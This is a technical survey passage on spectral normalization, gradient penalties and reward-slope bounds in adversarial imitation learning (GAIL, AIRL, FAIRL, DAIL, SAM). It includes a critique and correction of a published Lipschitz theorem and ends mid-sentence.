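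A later comparison by a different group, *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2018), supports most of this. The group tested three loss functions and two network designs on CIFAR-10 and on larger pictures of faces and bedrooms. They tried 24 preset combinations of hyperparameters for each method, then searched automatically for better ones. Spectral normalization and the gradient penalty each improved on a discriminator without either, but neither made training fully stable. The gradient penalty needed more searching. In one comparison, it took at least six hyperparameter settings to bring the FID below 100, whereas spectral normalization reached a lower FID with two.

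Kurach and colleagues recommend spectral normalization as the default when computing time is limited, and adding a gradient penalty when more is available. The two together did considerably better than the unregularized baseline, but the gain over one method alone was small for the effort involved. They suggest that the penalty still helps partly because the convolution shortcut allows the discriminator's slope to exceed 1.

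## The move into GAIL, AIRL and off-policy imitation, and which rewards stay bounded

GAIL appeared in 2016, before either the gradient penalty or spectral normalization existed, and does not limit the slope of the discriminator. AIRL, which Fu and colleagues published in 2018, does not limit it either. DAC and SAM brought the gradient penalty into imitation learning in 2018, the same year spectral normalization appeared.

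Researchers have also tried to reduce overfitting with standard remedies for overconfident classifiers. Blondé and colleagues list several, including a smaller network, extra expert data made by altering the real data, and noise on the labels. None of these limits the slope directly. In the version of label noise they tested, a random number between 0.7 and 1.2 replaces the expert's label of 1. The average label is 0.95, so on data the network can separate perfectly, the loss is lowest when $D$ is 0.95 on the expert's pairs, and the logit there settles near 2.9 instead of growing without limit. But the agent's labels stay at 0, so the logit on the agent's pairs can still fall without limit, and the slope can be very steep because the whole change can happen within a hundredth of a unit.

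Spectral normalization had reached imitation experiments by 2020, when Blondé and colleagues ran SAM with and without it to test whether normalizing the weights was enough to limit the discriminator's gradient. They preferred the gradient penalty. A year later, Orsini and colleagues compared seven ways of regularizing the discriminator and rated spectral normalization the best overall.

By 2025 the technique was familiar but not universal. Han, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, trained a planner to drive a small robot car and listed spectral normalization among the implementation details they consider well known. They found that normalizing the discriminator appeared to stabilize training and improve results, while normalizing the value network made no noticeable difference. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in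 *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used a gradient penalty by default and tried spectral normalization only as a variation.

### Rewards computed from a bounded logit

Spectral normalization limits the slope of the logit $f$, but the policy trains on a reward $r$ computed from $f$. By the chain rule,

$$\lVert \nabla r \rVert = |r'(f)| \, \lVert \nabla f \rVert ,$$

so if the logit's slope is at most $K$, the reward's slope is at most $K$ times the largest value of $|r'(f)|$. A reward therefore keeps the bound $K$ whenever its derivative with respect to $f$ lies between −1 and 1.

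Three common rewards pass this test. GAIL's $-\log(1-D)$ equals $\log(1+e^f)$, and its derivative is $e^f/(1+e^f)$, which is $D$. The second, $\log D$, equals $-\log(1+e^{-f})$ and has derivative $1-D$. The third, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, is $f$ itself, with derivative 1. Since $D$ is a probability, none of these derivatives exceeds 1. The third reward is often called "the AIRL reward", even in methods that use nothing else from AIRL. Han and colleagues use it this way, with the logit as the planner's reward.

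FAIRL, which Ghasemipour and colleagues introduced in 2020, fails the test. Its reward is $-f e^f$, which is highest at $f=-1$. With an ideal discriminator, this means the agent visits a pair about 2.7 times as often as the expert. The reward is negative wherever the expert visits more often than the agent, and it falls steeply as the ratio of expert to agent visits grows. Chirra and colleagues explain that the agent is meant to spread out first and then close in on the expert's behaviour from outside.

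The derivative of FAIRL's reward is $-(1+f)e^f$, whose magnitude is 1 at $f=0$, 22 at $f=2$ and 890 at $f=5$. A discriminator with $K=1$ can go from $f=5$ to $f=6$ over one unit of distance, which drops the reward from −742 to −2,421. The reward's slope is still bounded on a bounded region of inputs, but the bound grows exponentially with the largest logit in the region.

FAIRL did much worse than the other rewards in the first round of experiments by Orsini and colleagues, mainly with off-policy algorithms. They suspect the exponential in its reward is the cause, because FAIRL improved greatly when they clipped rewards above a threshold, while clipping did little for the others. Clipping also restores a loose bound on the slope. With a threshold of 10, the reward is constant once $f$ passes about 1.75, and the slope is at most about $16K$.

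A formula does not have to come from the theory of divergences. Chirra and colleagues searched for one automatically. They started from the four rewards above and had a language model combine and alter them. To score a candidate, they trained a policy on it and measured the Wasserstein distance between the policy's behaviour and the expert's. After 200 candidates, all evaluated on a miniature version of the arcade game Space Invaders, the best was

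$$r(f) = \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{sigmoid}(f)\,\big[\tanh(f)+1\big].$$

They call the resulting method DAIL. Half of the bracket is the same as $\operatorname{sigmoid}(2f)$, so the reward is a product of two sigmoids and its derivative is

$$r'(f) = \operatorname{sigmoid}(f)\operatorname{sigmoid}(2f)\big[\,3 - \operatorname{sigmoid}(f) - 2\operatorname{sigmoid}(2f)\,\big].$$

This peaks at about 0.42 near $f=0.37$, so the slope of DAIL's reward is at most $0.42K$. The reward itself stays between 0 and 1, and Chirra and colleagues think this bound contributes to DAIL's stability.

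A reward with a bounded slope can still be nearly flat. At $f=-2$ the derivative of DAIL's reward is 0.006, so a discriminator with $K=1$ gives the agent almost no guidance there. Chirra and colleagues consider this an advantage because they found that logits around −2 come from nearly random behaviour. DAIL gives such behaviour a reward of 0.002, while GAIL gives it 0.13, which they argue makes GAIL's signal noisier.

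GAIL's reward also flattens, but later. Its derivative is 0.12 at $f=-2$ and 0.007 at $f=-5$, while the derivative of $\log D$ is above 0.99 at $f=-5$. Limiting the logit's slope can therefore help GAIL in a second way, by keeping $f$ out of the range where the reward is flat. In the one-dimensional example, the unconstrained discriminator assigned the agent's data a logit of −5, and the one with $K=1$ assigned them logits between −1.5 and −0.5.

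With a spectrally normalized discriminator, DAIL averaged 0.80 and GAIL 0.32 on three miniature arcade games, where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert's score. This was DAIL's largest lead in the five regularization settings that Chirra and colleagues tried. The three games include the one used in the search. Both rewards are bounded because the logit is bounded, so having a bound cannot explain the difference.

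### A bound on D instead of the logit

Some methods constrain the probability $D$ rather than the logit. The gradient penalty of Blondé and colleagues is an example: in their formulas, it measures the slope of $D$. The two constraints sound alike, but the sigmoid between $f$ and $D$ makes them very different. Differentiating it gives

$$\nabla D = D(1-D)\,\nabla f .$$

The product $D(1-D)$ is never more than one quarter, so a logit with slope at most $K$ gives a $D$ with slope at most $K/4$. The reverse does not hold. If $D$ has slope at most $k$, the logit's slope can be as large as $k/\big(D(1-D)\big)$, which has no limit as $D$ approaches 0 or 1. The slopes of GAIL's reward and of $\log D$ are

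$$\lVert\nabla[-\log(1-D)]\rVert = \frac{\lVert\nabla D\rVert}{1-D}, \qquad \lVert\nabla \log D\rVert = \frac{\lVert\nabla D\rVert}{D}.$$

GAIL's reward can therefore be arbitrarily steep where $D$ is near 1, and $\log D$ can be arbitrarily steep where $D$ is near 0. If $D$ rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 over a distance of 0.01 (which a limit of $k=1$ allows), GAIL's reward rises by about 0.01, but $\log D$ rises by 4.6.

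DAIL's reward is an exception. In terms of $D$, it is $D^3/\big(D^2+(1-D)^2\big)$. The denominator is never below one half, so the reward's slope is bounded under either constraint. The table summarizes the results.

| Reward | Derivative in $f$ | Steepest slope if the logit's slope is at most $K$ | Steepest slope if the slope of $D$ is at most $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ (GAIL) | $D$ | $K$ | no limit near $D=1$ |
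| $\log D$ | $1-D$ | $K$ | no limit near $D=0$ |
| $\log D-\log(1-D)$, the logit | 1 | $K$ | no limit near $D=0$ or $D=1$ |
| $-f e^f$ (FAIRL) | $-(1+f)e^f$ | no limit | no limit near $D=0$ or $D=1$ |
| DAIL | between 0 and 0.42 | $0.42K$ | about $1.8k$ |

Blondé and colleagues use these slopes to argue for GAIL's reward over $\log D$. Early in training, the agent behaves badly and the discriminator scores its pairs near 0. The agent would benefit most from a smooth reward at this stage, but this is where $\log D$ can be steepest. The limit on the slope of GAIL's reward is lowest here, about $k$, and rises to $2k$ as the agent improves and $D$ approaches one half. The slope would lose its bound only if $D$ came close to 1 on the agent's own pairs, which they consider unrealistic. This could still happen if an agent pair falls right next to a demonstration the discriminator has memorized,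 although the penalty is meant to prevent such spikes.

The experiments by Blondé and colleagues do not isolate this mechanism. They report that GAIL's reward gave far better results than the sum of the two formulas, which is the logit. That sum contains the steep $\log D$ term, so the result fits the argument. But the gap was smaller on HalfCheetah, a running task and the only one they used in which an episode cannot end early, and they had expected this for a different reason. GAIL's reward is always positive, so an agent earns more by staying alive, whatever it does. A reward that can be negative may make it worthwhile to fall over and end the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues call this survival bias.

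The usual remedy is an absorbing state, an artificial state that marks the end of an episode and has its own learned reward. Orsini and colleagues found that GAIL's reward did much better than the alternatives on tasks with variable episode lengths, but that adding an absorbing state removed this advantage. With the absorbing state, the logit did best in every environment with demonstrations from a trained program, $\log D$ was only marginally worse, and GAIL's reward did best with demonstrations from people.

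Blondé and colleagues also used absorbing states, so survival bias may not fully explain their result. The two groups' results could differ because of the constraint. Orsini and colleagues tried several regularizers, including spectral normalization, which bounds the logit and so keeps $\log D$ from becoming steep. Comparing a limit on $D$ with the same kind of limit on $f$ would settle the question, but neither group made that comparison.

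### AIRL's two networks and its policy term

AIRL splits its discriminator into a reward network $g$ and a shaping network $h$:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The shaping terms nearly cancel over a discounted episode, because the $\gamma h(s')$ from one step removes the $-h(s)$ from the next, leaving only the values of $h$ at the first and last states. Shaping can therefore change the reward at individual steps without changing which policy is best. AIRL tries to separate the expert's aims from the original environment, with $g$ meant to capture the aims and $h$ the rest.

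Suppose spectral normalization limits the slope of each network to 1. The combined slope can be larger, because both networks read the current state. The gradient of $f$ with respect to the current state and action is the gradient of $g$ minus that of $h$, and two vectors of length at most 1 can differ by at most 2. The gradient with respect to the next state has length at most $\gamma$. The three inputs occupy separate coordinates, so the squares add up:

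$$\lVert \nabla f \rVert \le \sqrt{2^2 + \gamma^2} = \sqrt{4+\gamma^2}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ this is about 2.23. To get a joint limit of 1, one can divide the output by 2.23 or give each network a limit of 0.45.

This figure assumes that $s'$ can vary independently of $(s,a)$, but in the environment the next state depends on the current state and action. If a small change in $(s,a)$ can change the next state by up to $A$ times as much, the slope with respect to $(s,a)$ alone is at most $2+\gamma A$. For smooth motion, $A$ may be close to 1. At a contact, such as a foot that either catches a step or misses it, $A$ can be very large, and normalizing the networks does not reduce it.

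A more serious gap comes from the policy itself. AIRL computes the probability as

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi(a\mid s)},$$

so its logit is not $f$ but $f - \log \pi(a\mid s)$. This is also the reward for the policy. The extra term has a purpose: its average over the policy's actions is the policy's entropy, so it works as a bonus for randomness. But $\pi$ belongs to another network, which spectral normalization of $g$ and $h$ leaves untouched.

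For a single action drawn from a bell curve with mean $\mu(s)$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the term is

$$-\log \pi(a\mid s) = \frac{(a-\mu(s))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log\sigma + \text{constant},$$

and its derivative with respect to the action is $(a-\mu(s))/\sigma^2$. One standard deviation from the mean, this has size $1/\sigma$. It is 1 when $\sigma = 1$, 10 when $\sigma = 0.1$ and 100 when $\sigma = 0.01$. A policy usually becomes less random as it learns, so the term gets steeper during training while the limits on $g$ and $h$ stay where they were. If actions lie between −1 and 1 and $\sigma$ never falls below 0.1, a bound does exist, but it is 200.

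When the agent matches the expert perfectly, the ideal logit is 0 everywhere, which requires $f = \log\pi$. With $\sigma=0.1$, $f$ would need a slope of 10 one standard deviation from the mean. But the constraint on $g$ limits its contribution to at most 1, and $h$ can add to this only through the action's effect on the next state. If the networks cannot make up the rest, the reward stays higher for unusual actions than for typical ones, which favors a policy more random than the expert.

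Orsini and colleagues found that the policy term significantly hurt performance. In the navigation task of Han and colleagues, AIRL failed to learn both to drive to the goal and to circle it as the expert did, and they think the policy term was the likely cause. Neither group tested whether steepness was the reason. The term also requires a policy that assigns probabilities to actions, so it can't be used with the deterministic policies of SAM and DAC.

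### What practitioners have to set

The bound holds only if every weight matrix between the input and the logit is normalized. The discriminator of Han and colleagues has three such matrices, one for each of its two hidden layers of 32 units and one for the output. If only the first two were normalized and the last grew to a spectral norm of 5, the bound would be 5. In AIRL, both $g$ and $h$ need normalization.

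The biases need no normalization, so the network can still raise or lower the logit for all inputs by any amount. Spectral normalization therefore does not determine whether the logit reward is mostly positive or negative, and survival bias remains a separate problem.

The multiplier $K$ limits how confident the discriminator can be. To give one state-action pair a 10% probability of being the expert's and another 90%, the logits must differ by 4.4, so the pairs must be at least $4.4/K$ apart. If every input varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, two random pairs would typically be about $\sqrt{2n}$ apart, where $n$ is the number of inputs. That distance is 5.3 for the one-legged Hopper, which has 11 state variables and 3 action variables, and 28 for the humanoid, which has 376 and 17. Real joint angles and velocities are correlated, so these figures are only rough, but a limit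 of $K=1$ that restrains the discriminator on Hopper may hardly affect it on the humanoid. The right value can also depend on the discriminator's learning rate. Orsini and colleagues found a surprisingly strong interaction between that rate and the regularizer, and they recommend tuning the two together.

Scaling the inputs changes the limit, just as switching between degrees and radians does. Many implementations subtract each state variable's mean and divide by its standard deviation. A slope limit of $K$ on the scaled variable then becomes a limit of $K$ divided by the standard deviation on the original one. Suppose the statistics come from the demonstrations, and the expert holds its torso so steady that the angle has a standard deviation of 0.01 radians. An untrained agent that leans over by 1 radian is then 100 units away, and with $K=1$ the logit can differ by up to 100, so the constraint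 is almost absent in that direction. If the statistics come from the agent's own data, they change as it learns, and so does the limit in physical units.

Orsini and colleagues found that normalizing observations often mattered more than the choice of reward or reinforcement learning algorithm, but it helped in some environments and hurt in others. The better source for the normalization statistics also varied. They applied the same scheme to all the networks, so the effect may not come from the discriminator. Blondé and colleagues used running normalization for the policy and the Q-function but not for the discriminator, where it mostly hurt performance.

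The last setting is the scale of the reward relative to whatever keeps the agent's behaviour random. At each step, for example, Han and colleagues' planner samples 512 action sequences, predicts where each would lead over the next ten steps, and weights each sequence in proportion to $e^{R/\lambda}$, where $R$ is its total predicted reward and $\lambda$ is a temperature. A sequence whose total is higher by 1 gets 2.7 times the weight when $\lambda = 1$ and 22,000 times the weight when $\lambda = 0.1$. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. Han and colleagues start with a temperature of 1 and lower it gradually, which they found helps prevent an early collapse in training.

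An entropy bonus in ordinary reinforcement learning works the same way. If the policy maximizes reward plus $\alpha$ times its entropy, the best policy chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ includes the value of future randomness. With the logit as the reward, tightening the discriminator's slope limit from $K=10$ to $K=1$ shrinks differences in reward by a factor of ten if the discriminator was at the old limit. If $\alpha$ is unchanged, the policy becomes much more random and may imitate the expert less closely, even though the reward still ranks actions correctly. The adjustment is less exact for GAIL's reward, because its derivative with respect to the logit $f$ is $D$, which changes with $f$. Near $D = 0.5$, differences in reward are only about half the differences in $f$, so the same $\alpha$ has about twice the relative effect it would have with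 the logit reward.

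## The case that off-policy imitation needs a smooth reward

Blondé and colleagues argue that an off-policy imitator cannot learn well unless something limits the slope of its reward. They use a gradient penalty to limit it, but most of their argument would apply equally to spectral normalization. In one part, they trace how overfitting spreads from the discriminator to the Q-function and then to the policy. In the other, they present a theorem that limiting the reward's slope also limits the Q-function's slope. The proof contains an error, but a weaker version of the theorem holds.

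### How a spike in the reward reaches the policy

Suppose a discriminator has memorized the demonstrations. In some state the expert took a one-dimensional action $a^*$, and the logit falls linearly from +5 at $a^*$ to −5 at actions 0.01 away on either side. GAIL's reward is then 5.007 at $a^*$ and 0.007 at those neighbouring actions, with a slope close to 1,000 near the peak. Blondé and colleagues regard such peaks as the main cause of trouble in off-policy GAIL, because the rest of the algorithm reproduces them.

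The Q-network's target, $r(s,a) + \gamma\,Q(s',a')$, includes the full reward, so the Q-function acquires a spike about 5 high at the same action. SAM trains its policy by gradient ascent on the Q-function, so once the policy's action reaches the side of the spike, training pushes it to the top. The targets for all steps that lead to this state then include the spike. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value rises by 4.95 one step earlier, 4.5 ten steps earlier, and 1.8 a hundred steps earlier.

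The agent is now learning to reach one state from far away so that it can take one exact action there. If it misses by 0.01, it earns almost nothing. The next discriminator update may also move or remove the spike, which would leave all the earlier values wrong until the Q-network relearns them.

GAIL probably suffers less than SAM from a non-smooth reward because the two algorithms use values differently. GAIL samples random actions and would rarely land on a narrow spike in the reward. SAM differentiates the Q-function, and even a low spike has a steep slope if it is narrow enough. Bootstrapping also feeds the Q-network's own errors back into its targets. Blondé and colleagues think that GAIL suffers less because it estimates values from complete trajectories, where one unusually large reward is a small part of a long sum, and they use multi-step targets in SAM partly for this reason. But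 a bootstrapped target contains the same long sum, inside $Q(s',a')$. If an agent earns 0.69 per step and collects about 69 in total, a spike of 5 is about 7% of that total with either method.

Target policy smoothing, a technique from the reinforcement learning algorithm TD3, in effect smooths the Q-function but leaves the reward unchanged. It adds random noise to the next action $a'$ in the target, so that on average the target uses the Q-function's mean over nearby actions. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would lower the spike in the example from 5 to about 0.1. Blondé and colleagues analyse the technique as a penalty on the Q-function's slope with respect to the action, and they report that SAM still needed a penalty on the discriminator. They conclude that a smooth Q-function is not enough without a smooth reward.

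The formula for the target suggests a reason. The noise affects only the second term, $\gamma\,Q(s',a')$. The first term, $r(s,a)$, is not averaged, so a spike in the reward still produces a spike in the Q-function at the same state-action pair. The noise also smooths only over actions, so abrupt changes between neighbouring states remain.

### A reward that moves during training

Value estimates can diverge when reinforcement learning combines function approximation (a network in place of a table of values), bootstrapping and off-policy data. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad. SAM and DAC use all three, and Blondé and colleagues argue that a learned reward makes the combination more dangerous.

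It adds a source of error at every step. Let $e^r$ be the error in the learned reward and $e^Q$ the amount by which the Q-network misses its target. Following the targets forward through an episode gives

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\big(r_{t+k} - e^{r}_{t+k} - e^{Q}_{t+k}\big)\Big].$$

Errors in the reward therefore build up in the same way as errors in the Q-network. Their total depends on whether they tend to cancel. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted sum of independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 0.7, because the variances add. If every reward is too high by 0.1, the Q-function is too high by 10.

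The learned reward also changes while the Q-network trains, so the targets shift with the reward as well as with the network's own estimates. The discriminator learns from a replay buffer whose contents keep changing, and the Q-network may train on a different random sample from that buffer. Blondé and colleagues found that rescaling returns with running averages, a common remedy when rewards vary in size, did not help SAM and made it worse on two walking tasks. They suggest that the averages still contained rewards from outdated discriminators.

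A slope limit does not stop the reward from changing during training. It restricts how much the reward can vary between inputs at one moment, whereas most theory on changing rewards restricts how much they can vary over time. For example, an update to the discriminator's final bias can lower the logit by 1 for every input. If the logit is the reward and $\gamma = 0.99$, every value in an episode that never ends then falls by 100.

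The limit restricts differences between actions. If the reward's slope is at most $K$, two actions 0.1 apart in the same state cannot differ by more than $0.1K$ in immediate reward, so no update can change the gap between their rewards by more than $0.2K$. This gives some protection, because the policy chooses between actions by comparing their values, but it covers only the immediate reward. The Q-function also includes the consequences of each action, which the theorem addresses.

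### The theorem and its proof

Blondé and colleagues assume that the environment and the policy are deterministic and differentiable. The next state is $s' = F(s,a)$ and the policy's action is $a = \mu(s)$. The reward's slope is at most $\delta$ everywhere. Two more constants describe how quickly small differences can grow: $A$ bounds the Jacobian of $F$, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current state and action, and $B$ bounds the Jacobian of $\mu$. The theorem states that in an episode without end

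$$\lVert \nabla Q \rVert \le \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2 C}}, \qquad C = A^2\max(1,B^2),$$

provided that $\gamma^2 C < 1$.

The proof follows a small change in the current state and action through time. At each step, the dynamics and the policy can multiply its effect by at most $\sqrt{C}$, so the reward $k$ steps later has a slope of at most $\delta\,C^{k/2}$ with respect to the current pair. Discounting multiplies this by $\gamma^k$. The gradient of $Q$ is the sum of all these discounted gradients, and the proof bounds it with

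$$\Big\lVert \sum_k x_k \Big\rVert^2 \le \sum_k \lVert x_k \rVert^2,$$

where $x_k$ is the discounted gradient of the reward $k$ steps later.

Blondé and colleagues describe this step as the triangle inequality, but that inequality bounds the length of a sum by the sum of the lengths, whereas this step uses squared lengths. The squared version is false in general. For example, two identical vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length 2, whose squared length is 4, while the sum of their squared lengths is 2. The step would be valid if the gradients at different times were perpendicular, but the theorem's assumptions don't guarantee this.

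A very simple environment shows how much this matters. Let the state be one number that never changes, let the policy always take the same action, and let the reward be $r = \delta s$. Then $A = 1$, $B = 0$ and $C = 1$. The agent receives $\delta s$ at every step, so with $\gamma = 0.99$

$$Q = \delta s\,(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \cdots) = 100\,\delta s .$$

The Q-function's slope is $100\delta$, which exceeds the theorem's upper bound of $7.1\delta$. The version of the paper that Blondé and colleagues published in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2022 has the same step and bound.

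The same mistake appears earlier in the proof, in the calculation of growth over a single step. A change in the next state affects the next reward both directly and through the action the policy chooses there. The proof adds the squares of these two effects, although they can reinforce each other. Suppose the next state is $0.636(s+a)$, the policy is $\mu(s) = 0.9s$, and the reward is $r = \delta s$. Then $A$ and $B$ are both 0.9, the theorem's condition holds, and the theorem limits the Q-function's slope to $2.2\delta$. But the state grows by 21% per step, which a discount factor of 0.99 can't offset, so the slope increases without limit as the episode gets longer.

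Blondé and colleagues also write that if the reward changes at least at rate $\delta$, the Q-function changes at least at the rate in their bound. This does not follow, because their bound is an upper bound. For example, if the state changes sign at every step and $r = \delta s$, successive rewards nearly cancel, and the Q-function's slope is only about $0.5\delta$.

### A corrected bound

Both mistakes have a straightforward repair. If the next state moves by a distance $d$, the policy's action there moves by at most $Bd$. State and action are separate coordinates, so the next state-action pair moves by at most $d\sqrt{1+B^2}$. The current pair can move the next state by at most $A$ times its own change. One step therefore multiplies a difference by at most $A\sqrt{1+B^2}$, which is $\sqrt{C'}$ for

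$$C' = A^2(1+B^2).$$

The reward $k$ steps later then has a slope of at most $\delta\,(\sqrt{C'})^k$ with respect to the current pair. Adding the lengths, as the triangle inequality allows, gives

$$\lVert \nabla Q \rVert \le \delta\sum_{k\ge 0}\big(\gamma\sqrt{C'}\big)^k = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma\sqrt{C'}} \qquad \text{if } \gamma\sqrt{C'} < 1.$$

In the environment that never changes, $C' = 1$ and the bound is $100\delta$, which equals the true slope. No smaller bound can hold for every environment with the same constants.

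The main conclusion therefore still holds, but under a stricter condition. If differences shrink fast enough, a bounded reward slope still bounds the Q-function's slope, and halving $\delta$ halves the bound. The size of the bound changes, and the table compares the two formulas for a policy that ignores the state ($B = 0$), where $C$ and $C'$ are equal.

| $\gamma\sqrt{C}$ | Published bound | Corrected bound |
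|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.2\delta$ | $2\delta$ |
| 0.9 | $2.3\delta$ | $10\delta$ |
| 0.99 | $7.1\delta$ | $100\delta$ |
| 0.999 | $22\delta$ | $1{,}000\delta$ |

To guarantee a Q-function slope of at most 1 in the third row, the reward's slope must be at most 0.01. The published formula would have given a limit of 0.14.

The corrected formula closely resembles an older result for environments with randomness. As *Stepsize Learning for Policy Gradient Methods in Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2023) restates it, the Q-function's Lipschitz constant is

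$$L_Q = \frac{L_R}{1-\gamma L_P(1+L_\pi)} \qquad \text{if } \gamma L_P(1+L_\pi) < 1,$$

where $L_R$, $L_P$ and $L_\pi$ are the constants of the reward, the transitions and the policy. It follows from $L_Q = L_R + \gamma L_P(1+L_\pi)L_Q$, since the Q-function is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This formula has $1+L_\pi$ where the corrected bound has $\sqrt{1+B^2}$. The two factors correspond to different ways of measuring the distance between state-action pairs: adding the state and action distances gives the first, and Euclidean distance gives the second.

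*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) traces the use of Lipschitz continuity in reinforcement learning back to the 1970s. It lists earlier work including *On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making* (Rachelson and Lagoudakis, 2010) and a 2015 paper by Pirotta and colleagues.

*Adaptive Discretization for Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (2019) contains a related result for the best possible policy in an episode of fixed length. Its bound is also a sum of slopes with no square root, so when differences neither grow nor shrink, the bound increases in proportion to the number of steps left. In the corresponding case, the bound in Blondé and colleagues' published theorem increases only with the square root of that number. With 1,000 steps left, their bound increases by a factor of about 32 instead of 1,000.

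The bound for the best policy does not depend on the policy's slope. An agent in one state can always take the action that works best in a neighbouring state, so the maximum value cannot change faster than the value of a fixed action, however abruptly the best action changes. With discounting, the same reasoning gives a bound of $\delta/(1-\gamma A)$ if $\gamma A < 1$. But an adversarial imitator seldom has the best policy for its current reward, because the reward changes before the policy has fully adapted to it, so the bound that includes $B$ is the relevant one for most of training.

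### Can a walking robot meet the condition?

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the corrected bound requires $A\sqrt{1+B^2}$ to be below about 1.01, so differences may grow by at most about 1% per step, in every state and for every small change in state or action.

Blondé and colleagues measure $A$ with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which makes the condition harder to meet than necessary. If none of Hopper's 11 state variables changed during a step, the Jacobian with respect to the state would be the identity matrix, whose Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{11}$, or about 3.3. The condition would fail even though differences between states would not grow. The corrected proof also works with the spectral norm, which is 1 for the identity matrix.

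Even so, the condition is hard to satisfy. A robot's joint angles change only slightly in a hundredth of a second, so a small displacement in one mostly persists to the next step, and $A$ is usually at least about 1. With $A = 1$, $B$ must be below 0.14, and a policy with so small a $B$ would barely react when the robot tilts.

A policy that reacts strongly can make the Q-function smoother, but a bound based on the constants $A$ and $B$ cannot show this because every reaction counts as possible growth. Suppose the state $s$ is a robot's tilt, which grows by 10% per step without correction. The next state is $1.1s + a$, and the policy $\mu(s) = -0.6s$ halves the tilt at every step. Here $A = 1.49$, $B = 0.6$ and $\gamma\sqrt{C'} = 1.72$, so the condition fails. For an episode of 1,000 steps, the sum in the corrected bound exceeds $10^{200}\delta$, while the true slope of the Q-function with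 $r = \delta s$ is about $3.7\delta$.

Measuring the policy and dynamics together gives a more useful bound. Let $L$ be the most by which one step under the policy can stretch the difference between two states. Then

$$\lVert \nabla Q \rVert \le \delta\left(1 + \frac{\gamma\sqrt{C'}}{1-\gamma L}\right) \qquad \text{if } \gamma L < 1.$$

In the example, $L = 0.5$ and the bound is $4.4\delta$, close to the true value. A well-trained walker that recovers from small pushes might satisfy this condition during much of its stride, but an untrained one about to fall probably does not. Blondé and colleagues argue that a smooth reward matters most early in training.

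Ground contact is a more serious difficulty. Suppose a foot descends at 1 metre per second and each simulation step lasts 0.01 seconds. A foot that starts just under 1 centimetre above rigid ground lands during the step and its velocity drops to zero, while one that starts just over 1 centimetre up is still moving at full speed when the step ends. The next state jumps at that height, so $F$ is not differentiable there and no finite $A$ exists. If softer ground spread the change over a millimetre of starting height, $A$ would be finite but around 1,000.

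If $A$ and $B$ are finite, the bound for a finite episode is also finite, but it can be too large to be useful. Blondé and colleagues call this problem compounding variations and compare it to the compounding errors of behavioral cloning. If $\gamma\sqrt{C'} = 1.1$, the corrected bound is $\delta$ at the last step, $16\delta$ with ten steps left and about $138{,}000\delta$ with a hundred left. The Q-function is therefore hardest to bound at the start of an episode, when the current action affects the most future steps.

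The true Q-function can be steep as well. For example, a walking agent's foot might just clear an obstacle in one state and catch on it in a neighbouring state. If the foot clears, the agent walks on with $D = 0.5$ and a GAIL reward of 0.69 per step, but if it catches, the agent falls and stays down with $D = 0.1$ and a reward of 0.11 per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the values of the two states differ by about 59, however close the states are. A tighter limit on the reward's slope can reduce this difference only by making the rewards for walking and for lying on the floor more alike.

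Random noise in the environment can also limit the Q-function's slope. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) shows that the Q-function is smooth when values lie in a fixed range and transition probabilities change smoothly with the action. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that values lie between 0 and 100, and that the next state includes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If two actions move the average next state by 0.01, the two distributions of next states still overlap by 96%, so the future value can differ by at most about 4. The slope of the whole Q-function with respect to the action is at most about 395 plus the reward's own slope.

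*Adaptive Discretization for Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* has a similar result for episodes of fixed length, and neither result needs differences to shrink over time. But the reward's slope has little effect on these bounds. Lowering it from 10 to 1 in the example would reduce the bound from 405 to 396. The reward's range and the amount of noise matter far more. In a deterministic simulator, two different next states do not overlap, so this approach gives no bound.

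These bounds all apply to the exact Q-function for a fixed reward. SAM instead trains a network to approximate a Q-function whose reward keeps changing, and Blondé and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem applies to the network only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

The assumption about the reward is easier to meet. The theorem requires the reward's slope to be at most $\delta$ at every state and action the agent might reach. Spectral normalization ensures this with $\delta = K$ for GAIL's reward and a fully connected discriminator, up to small errors in the estimated norms. The penalty that Blondé and colleagues prefer constrains the slope only around sampled points.

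## The case that it works by steadying the discriminator's training

Spectral normalization limits how steep a discriminator can become, but it also changes how the discriminator learns. On the rival account, the benefit comes from this change in learning. Normalization would keep the discriminator useful throughout training by controlling the size of its weight updates while the agent's data keep shifting, and the smoother reward would be a side effect.

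Two findings support this view. On images, the version of spectral normalization that worked did not guarantee a slope limit of 1, and a version that enforced the limit did worse. In reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward, researchers got the same benefit by changing only the optimizer, without limiting the network's slope.

### What the optimizer receives

The weight gradient under spectral normalization follows from the quotient rule. A small change $dW$ in the raw matrix changes its spectral norm by $u_1^\top dW\, v_1$, so the normalized matrix $\bar W = W/\sigma(W)$ changes by

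$$d\bar W = \frac{1}{\sigma(W)}\Big(dW - (u_1^\top dW\, v_1)\,\bar W\Big).$$

Let $G = \mathbb{E}[\delta h^\top]$ be the ordinary gradient with respect to $\bar W$. Multiplying $G$ and $d\bar W$ entry by entry and adding up gives the change in the objective, and collecting the terms in $dW$ gives the formula of Miyato and colleagues:

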